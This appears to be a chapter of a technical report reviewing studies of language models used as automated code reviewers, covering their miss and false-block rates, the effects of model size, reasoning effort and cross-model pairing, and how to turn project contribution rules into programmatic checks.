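For abstention, a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the bug report before the agent starts and predicts success or failure. Its prompt includes five guidelines that the researchers drew up from other bugs, such as checking whether the report points to a precise place in the code. If the model gives "success" a probability below 0.5, the agent skips the bug. Abstention improves the results even though the validation step uses the same bug report. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that this is because a reviewer is easier to persuade when it sees a patch.

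With abstention and the strictest validation, about half the patches shown were correct, but only 12 of the 174 bugs had any patch to show. Because that rate is an average over 12 bugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. A team that reviews pull requests one at a time also couldn't apply the top-tenth rule directly, because it needs a batch of patches to rank. The team would have to set a fixed cutoff from past patches and check periodically that it still worked.

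The researchers also tested a reviewer that had no fix specification and read the full record of the agent's run. When asked for a yes/no verdict, it rejected only 7% of the bad patches, compared with 58% for the reviewer with a specification. Because the researchers changed two things at once, the comparison doesn't show whether the lower rate came from the missing specification or from the agent's account of its own work.

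Validation also helped with 198 null-pointer bugs, which crash a program when it tries to use a value that isn't there. Google's systems had reported these bugs automatically and recorded where each crash happened. Keeping only the top tenth of patches raised the share that people accepted from 0.38 to 0.62. The code's owners judged some of these patches and the researchers judged the rest, so this result is more subjective than one based on hidden tests.

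Validation helped less when a good test already existed. Google also has tools called sanitizers that watch running programs for faults such as memory errors. Each of the 50 sanitizer reports in the study came with a test that reproduced the bug. Half the patches that passed this test were correct, and strict validation raised that to 62%. But a developer who read four of the passing patches for a bug would find a correct one 74% of the time without a reviewing model.

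One wrong acceptance closely resembles the backup mistake. A bug report asked for a number to be displayed differently in one case. The developers made the decimal point optional and changed only the relevant parts of the program. The agent changed a shared constant from true to false, which removed the decimal point everywhere. The second call accepted the patch because the specification named the right function but didn't limit the change to particular uses of it, which shows that a wrong specification can mislead the reviewer just as a vague request can.

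The 174 bugs don't show how well validation works on infrastructure code, because the researchers excluded changes to configuration languages.

### Tracing the code without running it

A reviewer may approve a bad patch because it assumes that a function does what its name suggests. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tried to prevent this with a form that the model has to fill in before giving a verdict. They call the method "semi-formal reasoning". The model can search and read the repository, but it can't run the project's code or tests. For two patches that attempt the same fix, it has to:

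1. State what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. Follow the code that each test would run, under each patch, and predict whether the test passes.
3. Name a test that would give different results, if there is one.
4. Conclude whether the patches are equivalent, meaning that every test gives the same result for both.

Their main example comes from Django, a popular framework for building websites. Two patches try to print the last two digits of a year before 1000:

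```
Patch 1: format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
Patch 2: '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

For the year 476, both patches seem to give "76", and a model without the form declared them equivalent. With the form, the model looked up `format` and found that the file defines its own function with that name. That function expects a date, so Patch 1 crashes because it passes a number.

The 93% result comes from a test on 200 patches by a coding agent, half of them correct. The reviewing model compared each patch with the project's real fix and could also read the tests that came with that fix. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 86% of the patches in a single call with no access to the repository. Its accuracy was 87% when it could explore the repository and 93% when it also used the form, which roughly doubled the number of steps. A simple program that compared the text of the two patches, without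 any model, was right on 73%.

Ugare and Chandra found three main causes for the remaining errors:

- The model did not trace the code all the way and assumed what a function would do.
- The code called an outside library whose source was not available, and the model guessed its behaviour from function names.
- The model noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that it would not affect the tests.

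The 93% figure depends on the reference patch and the tests, which let the model decide only whether a patch behaves like a fix known to be right. A reviewer at the merge gate has to decide whether the patch is right without a correct version to compare it with. Ugare and Chandra designed the test for training coding models, where a reference patch often exists and running millions of tests takes a lot of computation. A team that already has good tests for a change should usually run them.

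In a later study, *Agentic Interpretation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the repository, the patch and the text of the tests, but no reference patch, and asked whether the patch would pass. They adapted Ugare and Chandra's form and used two sets of recent patches, each half good and half bad. With the form, Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, was right 69% of the time on both sets. With an ordinary prompt, it was right 70% of the time on one set and 66% on the other, so the form gave no clear advantage.

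The drop from 93% to 69% reflects the harder patches He et al. chose as well as the missing reference patch. One of their sets consists mostly of issues where some agents' patches passed and others failed, and the other pairs a passing attempt with a failing one by the same agent. They also ran the form and the ordinary prompt only once each. Still, their test is closer to what a merge gate needs. Guessing would score 50%, so 69% is too low for a reviewer that approves changes by itself.

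In their own system, He and colleagues add a program that decides whether the model may give its verdict. The program refuses an approval if the model has recorded that any test would fail or hasn't cited a real line of code for each test it traced. With GLM-5, an open model that had approved nearly everything, this almost tripled the share of bad patches rejected on one set and wrongly blocked only a few more good ones. With Opus 4.8, the improvement was too small for the researchers to claim an effect. The program can check that a cited line exists, but not that it supports the model's conclusion.

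Reviewers with even less information accepted more bad patches. In the main part of his study, Li showed three models only the issue and the patch, using patches that 35 versions of a simple coding agent wrote for 250 issues. Depending on the model, the reviewer typically accepted 40% to 66% of the failed patches and rejected 10% to 22% of the good ones. Li used the projects' tests to decide which patches had failed, so a few of the failed patches that the models accepted may have been fine.

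On the same issues, the reviewers also accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern with a second coding agent. The study is observational, but a plausible explanation is that stronger agents make mistakes that look more like correct code. A team that measured the miss rate on an older agent may therefore underestimate it for a newer, stronger one.

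### Rejecting correct code

In other tests, reviewing models have mostly made the opposite mistake. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python functions and asked whether each met a written requirement. The functions came from three public benchmarks with 737 tasks in total, and each task had a correct and a buggy version. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models, and they could not run the code.

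Each model reviewed each function with three prompts. One required only a yes or no, another also required an explanation, and the longest required the model to explain any rejection and then fix the code. The longest prompt usually led models to reject more correct functions. In one benchmark, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 43 of the 164 correct functions when it gave only a verdict, and 120 when it also had to explain and fix. However, the number of buggy functions it accepted fell from 4 to 0.

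Jin and Chen call this "overcorrection" and sorted the models' reasons for 4,190 wrong rejections. Almost half were claims of a logic error, often without an input that would show it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13% were claims of a boundary mistake, such as an off-by-one error, and 12% came from misreading the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling the models to ignore style would have prevented few of these rejections.

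GPT-4o also sometimes rejected code that its own explanation described as correct. When models correctly rejected buggy code, they nearly always described the symptom accurately, but they often assigned the cause to a different category than the benchmark did.

To reduce false blocks, Jin and Chen used the model's proposed fix as evidence. Their filter runs the original function and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra model-generated inputs. It overturns the rejection if both pass and give the same outputs, since the fix then made no meaningful difference, or if the original passes and the fix fails. On the 164-task benchmark, this cut the average false-block rate from 55% to 16%.

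### The same test with corrected labels

These results depend on whether the functions treated as correct really are correct. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the study with six newer models in November 2026, after checking the benchmarks.

The largest benchmark, with 533 of the 737 tasks, had test code that defined the checks but never called them, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. Those 533 tasks contained only 91 different requirements, so one wrong label could count against a model several times. Some of the supposedly correct functions in the benchmarks failed stronger tests.

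Farrag removed programs whose labels the stronger tests contradicted or could not check, and added Java versions of some tasks. He calls the remaining labels "audited". He then examined the programs labelled correct that the models still rejected. This search eventually found real defects in 79 of the 424 programs labelled correct that had survived the audit. In many cases, a model that rejected one of these programs had named the actual defect. Farrag removed the 79 programs and resolved other disputed labels to produce a further set of "adjudicated" labels.

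| Correct programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, average of five models | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Replication, original labels and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Replication, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Replication, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same programs and scoring, so the large drop between them can't come from the corrected labels. The models, their settings and the way Farrag accessed them all changed, and we can't tell from the study how much each change contributed. Correcting the labels then removes many of the remaining false blocks. The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for defects mainly among programs that a model had rejected. Defective programs that every model accepted would still count as correct acceptances.

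Together, the two studies provide evidence that models reject more correct code when asked for an explanation and a fix. On the audited labels, this rejection rate rose for all six newer models, by an average of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). The studies don't show that current models reject most correct code. The original average of 61% reflects older models and faulty labels, so it is a poor guide to how a current reviewer will behave.

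The longer prompt also has benefits that a false-block rate doesn't measure. In one review, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a greatest-common-divisor function, showing that the inputs 35 and 21 would make the function call itself forever with the same values. The model's proposed fix returned the right answer, 7. Among correct rejections of buggy programs, 93% of the proposed fixes passed the tests. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug, though no person checked those judgments.

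Farrag worked out what this would mean for 100 programs, of which 10 are buggy, using the adjudicated rates.

| Per 100 programs | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | none | 9.2 |

The longer prompt produces two extra false blocks and about nine working fixes. If an automated job uses only the pass/fail result, the extra false blocks bring no benefit. If a developer or an agent will repair the code anyway, the fixes probably outweigh the extra false blocks. About a third of the rejections would still be of correct code, so someone should confirm the reported fault before changing anything. When models rejected correct programs and proposed a fix, 29% of those fixes failed the tests or did not run.

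Running code reduced false blocks only modestly. Farrag showed the models what each program returned for the examples in its requirement, which lowered false blocks by 1.5 percentage points on the audited labels and had no clear effect on the adjudicated ones. Jin and Chen's filter still worked with functioning tests, but it cut false blocks only from 12.5% to 8.6%. One reason is that many of the "correct" programs that were still rejected did have defects.

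Farrag also let a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, run code during its reviews. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18%. When it ran commands, it nearly always replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only that. Running only the fix can show that the fix works, but not that the original was broken. A team that gives a reviewer tools should ask it to run the submitted code first, on the input that supposedly makes it fail.

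Reviews of self-contained hardware designs show a similar pattern. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed modules written in a chip-design language. Eleven of the models each missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct ones.

Li's reviewers, by contrast, missed 40% to 66% of failed patches. The kind of code under review probably explains much of the difference. The short functions usually contained a deliberately planted bug, and the reviewer could see the whole program. When a patch to a large project fails, the agent was trying to write correct code, and whether the patch works may depend on files the reviewer hasn't read. Most pull requests are more like Li's patches, so a low miss rate on short functions is not good evidence that a reviewer will catch mistakes like the backup edit.

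## Choosing the reviewing model: size, effort and family

A team can run the same review with a large or small model, and with low or high reasoning effort. It can use the model that wrote the change or one from another company. These choices affect what a review costs, how many bad changes it misses and how many good ones it blocks.

### The case for a small reviewer

Checking work is often easier than doing it. Someone can confirm that a crossword answer fits even if they couldn't have thought of it. If the same is true of code, a small, cheap model could review a large model's work, and a team could afford to review every change. Auto mode already depends on this idea, since its default classifier is smaller than the largest models people use as agents.

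In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved difficult math problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. Their judgments agreed with those of human annotators more often than their steps were correct. This suggests that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks. But exceeding the share of correct steps is a low bar, because if 70% of the steps are correct, a checker that approves every step will agree with the annotators 70% of the time.

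Checking an answer can also take fewer tokens than writing one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o used an average of 483 tokens per mathematics problem when it wrote the answers and 193 when it checked answers from a much smaller model, with the same final accuracy. Because the larger model did the checking, this is not evidence that small models can review well.

### Three sizes at three levels of effort

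In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang tested model size and effort together on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django issues in SWE-bench Verified. All 90 passed the benchmark's own tests. After running stronger tests and checking the labels manually, the researchers counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. A reviewer at the merge gate is there to catch wrong patches like these, which ordinary tests miss.

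Three Anthropic models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. Opus is the most capable of the three, and the other two are smaller. The effort setting controls how much a model thinks, uses tools and writes before it answers. The reviewers had the issue and the patched repository, and they could run code and write their own tests. Their instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

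| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Mean cost per review | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4¢ | 22 s |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5¢ | 39 s |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0¢ | 49 s |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3¢ | 17 s |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7¢ | 19 s |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7¢ | 30 s |
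| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2¢ | 19 s |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4¢ | 28 s |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8¢ | 59 s |

Effort made more difference than size. Raising effort from low to high cut Haiku's miss rate by 27 percentage points, while Haiku and Opus were only 6 points apart at high effort. Haiku at high effort missed fewer wrong patches than Opus at low effort, for less than a fifth of the price. It cost about 8% as much as Opus at medium effort but took longer.

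The most useful effort level depended on the model. Opus's verdicts at medium and high effort differed on only 3 of the 55 wrong patches, so high effort added almost nothing. Haiku's differed on 15, mostly because high effort caught patches that medium had accepted. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without thinking, 6 of them wrong. Every review in the experiment that skipped thinking ended in approval. Farrag cites an earlier benchmark on which models that think before answering also judged code better than models that don't.

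Shen and colleagues preregistered their plan only for Opus, so the results for the smaller models are exploratory. The sample is also too small to show whether Haiku at high effort is as good as Opus at medium effort.

The price difference looks less important when compared with the cost of mistakes. Suppose 1,000 patches have passed their tests and 167 are wrong, the same share that the stronger tests rejected among passing Django patches in general.

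| Per 1,000 patches | Opus, medium | Haiku, high |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches caught | 88 | 82 |
| Wrong patches accepted | 79 | 85 |
| Correct patches blocked | 48 | 95 |
| Cost of the reviews | $95 | $8 |

For an extra $87, Opus catches about six more wrong patches and blocks 47 fewer correct ones. The figures for blocked correct patches come from 2 and 4 rejections out of 35, so the real gap could be much smaller or larger. But if it is close to 47, the developer time spent on the extra false blocks will cost far more than $87. Price is a stronger argument for a small model at the action boundary, where one task can require dozens of reviews.

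Neither model is a strong filter for incorrect patches. Before review, 83% of these patches are correct. Of the patches the reviewer accepts, 91% are correct with Opus and 90% with Haiku.

### Whether the misses were mistakes

The stronger tests come from the project's official fixes, and they may check behaviour that the issue never mentioned. For each of the 55 wrong patches, Shen and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 whether the issue required the tested behaviour. Its answer was yes for 6, no for 32 and unclear for 14. The other 3 failed no test, but the researchers had found inputs that those patches handled incorrectly.

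Opus at medium effort accepted 1 of the 6 clear cases, and Haiku at high effort accepted 2. Each accepted 17 of the 32 doubtful cases. A miss rate near 50% therefore probably overstates how often these reviewers approve a patch that fails the request. Six cases are too few to estimate the true rate, and no person checked Opus's judgments. When the researchers removed the 32 doubtful patches, the benefit of high effort over low was no longer clear for any of the models.

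The corrected labels may also favour the reviewers, because the researchers changed 11 of them after seeing the verdicts. With the original labels, miss rates at high effort were 6 to 10 points higher.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described in its feedback the defect that the tests check for, but passed the patch anyway. A merge gate that uses only the verdict discards that information. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix also has.

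Opus had probably seen many of the official fixes in training, since it reproduced every new line of the fix from the issue text alone for 38 of 67 issues. Remembering the fix did not help it review. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fixes it fully remembered and 27% for issues whose fixes it partly remembered. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, or those issues may have been harder. The model would not remember fixes to private code, so a team's own miss rate could differ considerably.

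Two of the three researchers are from Trust My Bot, whose software runs an AI review before every push. They therefore have a stake in the subject, although the results do not make a strong case for AI review.

### Larger models in other studies

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of sizes. Six models from earlier or smaller tiers reviewed 122 patches by GPT-5.4, 90 of them defective. In one condition, the reviewer received an organized summary of the patch, the requirements and possible gaps, which no independent check had confirmed. In the other, it also received the result of the project's official tests.

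| Reviewer (parameters) | Defects caught, unchecked summary | Correct patches rejected, unchecked summary | Defects caught, test results | Correct patches rejected, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32 billion) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72 billion) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
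| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 (not published) | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With the unchecked summary, each model rejected good patches almost as often as bad ones, so none was much better than guessing. Some models were stricter than others, and the largest model with a published size caught the fewest defects.

With the test results, even the smallest model was nearly perfect, but the same tests had decided which patches counted as defective, so the reviewer only had to read the results correctly. Teams rarely have tests this decisive, and a team that did would not need the reviewer.

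Guo and colleagues also tried to produce the evidence automatically. A model wrote a test from the issue and the patch, and the system kept the test only if it failed on the original code. If the test still failed after the patch, rejecting the patch was right 82% of the time. If it passed, accepting the patch was right only 30% of the time, barely above the 26% of patches that were correct overall. The complete system, which passed unresolved cases to the 8-billion-parameter model, caught 76% of defects but rejected 66% of good patches. That model made 19 of the 21 wrong rejections. A test that still fails after the patch is therefore useful evidence against it, whatever the size of the reviewer.

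Newer models don't necessarily avoid these problems. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, review one another's code. Each model reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The four Claude models and three Chinese models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

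Subtracting the miss rate and the false-block rate from 100% gives a single score, which is zero for a reviewer that guesses. None of the ten models scored above 15%, while Opus at medium effort scored 47% in Shen and colleagues' study. The gap has no single clear cause because the studies used different code, instructions and labels. Error rates from one study are therefore a poor guide to error rates on another codebase.

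Cuadron and Gupta's results also show that a model's family (its developer and product line) can affect its strictness more than its judgment. If a team replaces a Claude reviewer with a GPT one and sees many more blocks, the new reviewer may be stricter without having better judgment.

### Starting a fresh conversation

The simplest reviewer is the agent itself, asked to check its own work before it finishes. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, found that 78% to 85% of an agent's repeated checks changed nothing in the code. The agent that kept checking itself solved 36.8% of the issues, while agents that started again from scratch solved 43% to 44% in fewer steps. Self-checking can fail because an agent's tests can contain the same misreading of the issue as its patch.

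A team can instead use fresh-context review, in which the same model reviews the change in a new conversation, without the reasoning that produced it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song compared this with review in the original conversation and review by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150.

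Song scored the reviewers with F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that were planted errors. A perfect reviewer scores 100%.

| Reviewer | F1, all 30 items |
|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 27.1% |
| Claude, second pass in the same conversation | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh conversation | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model | 24.0% |

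Review in a fresh conversation scored 1.5 points higher than review in the original one, but that difference could easily be chance. Only a second pass in the same conversation scored clearly lower than review in a fresh one, and the reviewer produced more false findings on that pass. All the scores are low, partly because reviewers got no credit for finding genuine errors that nobody had planted.

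This is weaker evidence for fresh-context review than one might expect. The fresh reviewer also could not see the original request, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Song excluded one set of same-conversation reviews because he could not confirm that they were unedited model output, and the other records of Claude's reviews are unverified. Still, opening a new conversation takes almost no effort, and a team that does so should pass on the original request.

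### Using a different model

GPT-5.4 had the highest score in Song's experiment, but its lead over Claude reviewing in a fresh conversation could have been due to chance. On the ten Python modules, Claude scored slightly higher, 40.7% against 37.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work, so being a different model gave it no visible advantage.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested whether it matters which model writes the code and which reviews it. They used 116 programming puzzles with hidden tests and two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which they ran through Codex. The reviewer read the puzzle and the draft and returned a final program, but could not run anything.

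| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Pass rate before review | Pass rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% |

Claude's review improved Codex's drafts a great deal, while Codex's review made Claude's drafts worse overall. Claude was the stronger programmer on these puzzles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pairing from the effect of having a stronger reviewer. Codex also had only ten failing Claude drafts to fix, which left it little room to improve the total. But it broke 12% of Claude's working drafts, while Claude broke 6% of Codex's.

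The harm came partly from requiring the reviewer to return a complete program even when it had no objection. In one case, Codex replaced a working method with a different one that failed. A reviewer that only comments can't break a change directly, and rerunning the tests after a rewrite would expose some of the damage. The fixes also varied in importance, and one of Claude's only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading program from reading the code.

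Even the best pairing did not beat Claude working alone. A Codex draft with Claude's review passed 89.7% of the time and cost 44 cents, while Claude's unreviewed draft passed 91.4% and cost 23 cents. On these puzzles, a team with access to both models would have done better to let the stronger one write the code. The results may not carry over to changes in a large repository, where a reviewer has to find the relevant files and can usually run tests.

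### What two reviewers miss together

Using two reviewers and requiring both to approve seems safer than relying on either. The benefit depends on whether they miss the same changes. If each misses a share *m* of bad changes and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that gets past both is:

both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent, and 1 means both reviewers always miss the same changes. If *m* is 45%, about 20% of bad changes would get past both reviewers at a correlation of 0, and about 33% at a correlation of 0.5.

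The second reviewer also adds false blocks, because either reviewer can stop a good change. The table assumes that each reviewer alone blocks 10% of good changes and that their false blocks are as correlated as their misses.

| Correlation | Bad changes that both miss | Good changes that at least one blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 19.0% |
| 0.3 | 27.7% | 16.3% |
| 0.5 | 32.6% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 45.0% | 10.0% |

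A team could reduce false blocks by blocking a change only when both reviewers object. If the reviewers were independent, this rule would block only 1% of good changes, but the miss rate would rise from 45% to about 70%.

Measured correlations between two reviewers' misses are well above zero. In Shen and colleagues' study, Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort both missed 21 of the 55 wrong patches (38%). Independent reviewers with the same miss rates would both have missed 24%, so the correlation was about 0.57. In Song's experiment, one fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review both missed 65 of the 150 planted errors (43%). Independent reviewers would both have missed 36%, so the correlation was about 0.31.

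The lower figure for the pair from different companies is encouraging, but the two experiments used different material. In Song's own, more direct comparison, the mixed pair found 57% of the planted errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 43%. The mixed pair beat two GPT-5.4 reviews by only 4 points, which could be chance. GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer overall, so much of the gain over the Claude reviews may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

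Other research also casts doubt on whether a different company's model will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Errors matched slightly more often between models from the same company, but they also matched more often between more accurate models, even across companies, and this effect was stronger. Multiple-choice questions differ greatly from code review, but the pattern suggests that a team choosing two excellent reviewing models may get less variety in their mistakes than it expects.

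Models share errors in other judging tasks too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Google model and an Alibaba model had the most similar errors of any two different models in the study, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that a checker from another family would share fewer errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cheap specialised judges made mistakes where general language models did, so combining the two gained little.

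Low correlation doesn't guarantee a usable gate either. In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, Rajan (2025) combined four checkers for logic, security, speed and style, mostly built from fixed rules. Their scores correlated at only 0.05 to 0.25. Together they caught 76% of the buggy programs in a set of 99 samples, but they also blocked half of the 28 correct ones. An earlier version had blocked 80% of the correct programs, and most of the improvement came from no longer blocking changes over style. Averaging the scores of weak checkers isn't a reliable remedy, according to *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), partly because the checkers vary widely in accuracy.

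All reviewers will miss some of the same errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using a model from another family can reduce shared errors, but that the model cannot detect a requirement nobody wrote down. If the backup request was only "cut backups to one day", two reviewing models from different companies could both approve the edit to the shared file.

### What a team can choose

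A strong model at medium effort is a reasonable starting point for reviews at the merge gate, working in a fresh conversation with the original request, the test results and the ability to run code. A review by Opus 5.5 with this setup costs about ten cents. If volume makes that too expensive, a small model at high effort is a better way to save money than a large model at low effort. The team then needs a rule for reviews without a usable verdict, because Haiku at high effort failed to return one in 2 of 90 reviews.

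A team using only one reviewing model has little reason to require that it come from a different family than the coding model. The reviewer's ability matters more, and a reviewer weaker than the coding model may do harm if it can rewrite the code. A second reviewer makes most sense where a missed error would do serious damage, as with changes to production data. Until the team knows how often the second reviewer is wrong, sending its objections to a person as questions is safer than letting them block changes automatically.

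The published error rates vary so much that a team should test candidates on its own history. It could take 50 past changes that later needed fixing and 50 that didn't, have each candidate review all 100, and record which ones it accepts. At ten cents a review, that costs about $10 per candidate. With 50 bad changes, a measured miss rate of 45% is uncertain by about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the test can rule out a poor reviewer but can't rank two similar ones. The records also show how many bad changes two candidates both miss, which is better evidence of their independence than the fact that different companies made them.

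## Turning a project's written rules into checks

A reviewing model can enforce a project's conventions only if someone supplies them. Most teams have already written some down in a contribution guide, in comments on old pull requests, or in a coding-agent instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`.

Writing a rule down does not enforce it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that only 4% to 16% of the security rules developers put in `CLAUDE.md` have a matching built-in control. The rest are advice, and agents may never read rules kept in other files. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents opened the files containing open-source projects' rules in only 3.5% of runs, not counting `AGENTS.md`, which loads automatically.

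A team can turn each rule into a grader that returns pass or fail. It can rarely reuse another project's graders, because projects' conventions conflict. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that, among instruction files with rules on code review, 7.0% include a rule to check style and 7.7% include a rule not to nitpick it.

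### From a sentence to a checker

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, converted the documentation of 12 open-source Python projects into a benchmark called SWE-CC. Claude Opus 5 did most of the reading and wrote the code. One of its rules comes from SymPy, a library for algebra, whose guide says of commit messages: "Keep the first line 71 characters or less". The conversion has five steps:

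1. **Collect the sources.** The model gathers the pages meant for contributors, along with files outside the documentation, such as pull request templates. It reads the raw text, because templates often keep instructions in comments that a web page hides.
2. **Extract single obligations.** A sentence with two requirements becomes two rules. Each rule keeps its original wording and any exception stated nearby.
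3. **Filter.** A rule stays only if the agent's work leaves evidence that a program can inspect, the rule governs the contributor's own actions, and it is mandatory.
4. **Write the code.** Each rule becomes a precondition, which selects what the rule applies to, and a postcondition, which judges each selected item.
5. **Test the code.** The checker has to give the right verdict on a case that satisfies the rule, a case that violates it and a case where it doesn't apply.

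For the SymPy rule, the checker amounts to this:

```
commits = every commit the agent made            # precondition
if there are none: NOT APPLICABLE

for each commit:                                 # postcondition
    if length(first line of message) > 71: VIOLATED
otherwise: SATISFIED
```

A first line of 41 characters should pass and one of 93 should fail. If the agent made no commit, the rule doesn't apply. A checker that mistakenly required fewer than 71 characters would also get these three cases right, so cases of exactly 71 and 72 characters are worth adding.

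The precondition should select every situation where a rule applies, not just violations. For the rule "do not force-push", it should select every push, and the postcondition should check for the force option. If the precondition selected only forced pushes, the check could never record a pass, and the team could not tell how often agents followed the rule.

A checker also must not penalize an agent for existing code. SWE-CC applies formatting rules only to the lines an agent changed, so an agent that fixes one line in an old file doesn't fail because of formatting errors elsewhere in the file.

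The model extracted 1,759 rules from the 12 projects. Of these, 989 concerned something the benchmark could observe and check, and 823 of those were mandatory. A rule's wording doesn't always show whether the rule is mandatory. Django's 72-character limit is much like SymPy's, but the surrounding text permits exceptions, so SWE-CC treats it as a recommendation and doesn't check it.

### Rules that code can decide

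One way to tell whether code can check a rule is to try to write down exactly what would break it. If that description needs a word like "reasonably" or "appropriate", SWE-CC classifies the rule as a matter of judgement and leaves it out.

Many of the remaining rules leave room for interpretation. Dang and colleagues labelled 294 of the 823 checkers exact and 529 approximate. An approximate checker looks for a visible sign that the rule was followed. Django's commit messages, for instance, should be in the past tense, so the checker looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms. On 3,661 commits by agents, the checker agreed with a reader 99.6% of the time. Its mistakes included rejecting "Doc'd", short for "documented".

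The first three rules below come from SWE-CC, and the last three are invented for the backup example.

| Rule | How to check it | What the check can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First line of a commit message has at most 71 characters | Count them | Nothing, if the code is right |
| Commit messages use the past tense | Look for known verb forms | Unusual forms |
| The API reference lists every deprecated function | Look for an edit to the list alongside each new deprecation | The edit may name a different function |
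| Production keeps backups for at least seven days | Read the value in Terraform's plan | Databases of a type the author forgot |
| A change affects only the environments named in the request | Have a model compare the request with the plan | Vague requests |
| Settings shared between environments have a good reason to be shared | Ask a person, or a model with a rubric | People may disagree about what is a good reason |

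Some rules can't be checked from the finished files alone. Checking that new tests cover the bug also requires the old code, as does FrontierCode's check for empty tests. Checking that the agent ran the tests before committing requires a record of its commands. In SWE-CC, 66 checkers compare two versions of the code and 73 read the agent's record. When the necessary evidence is missing, the checker returns no verdict.

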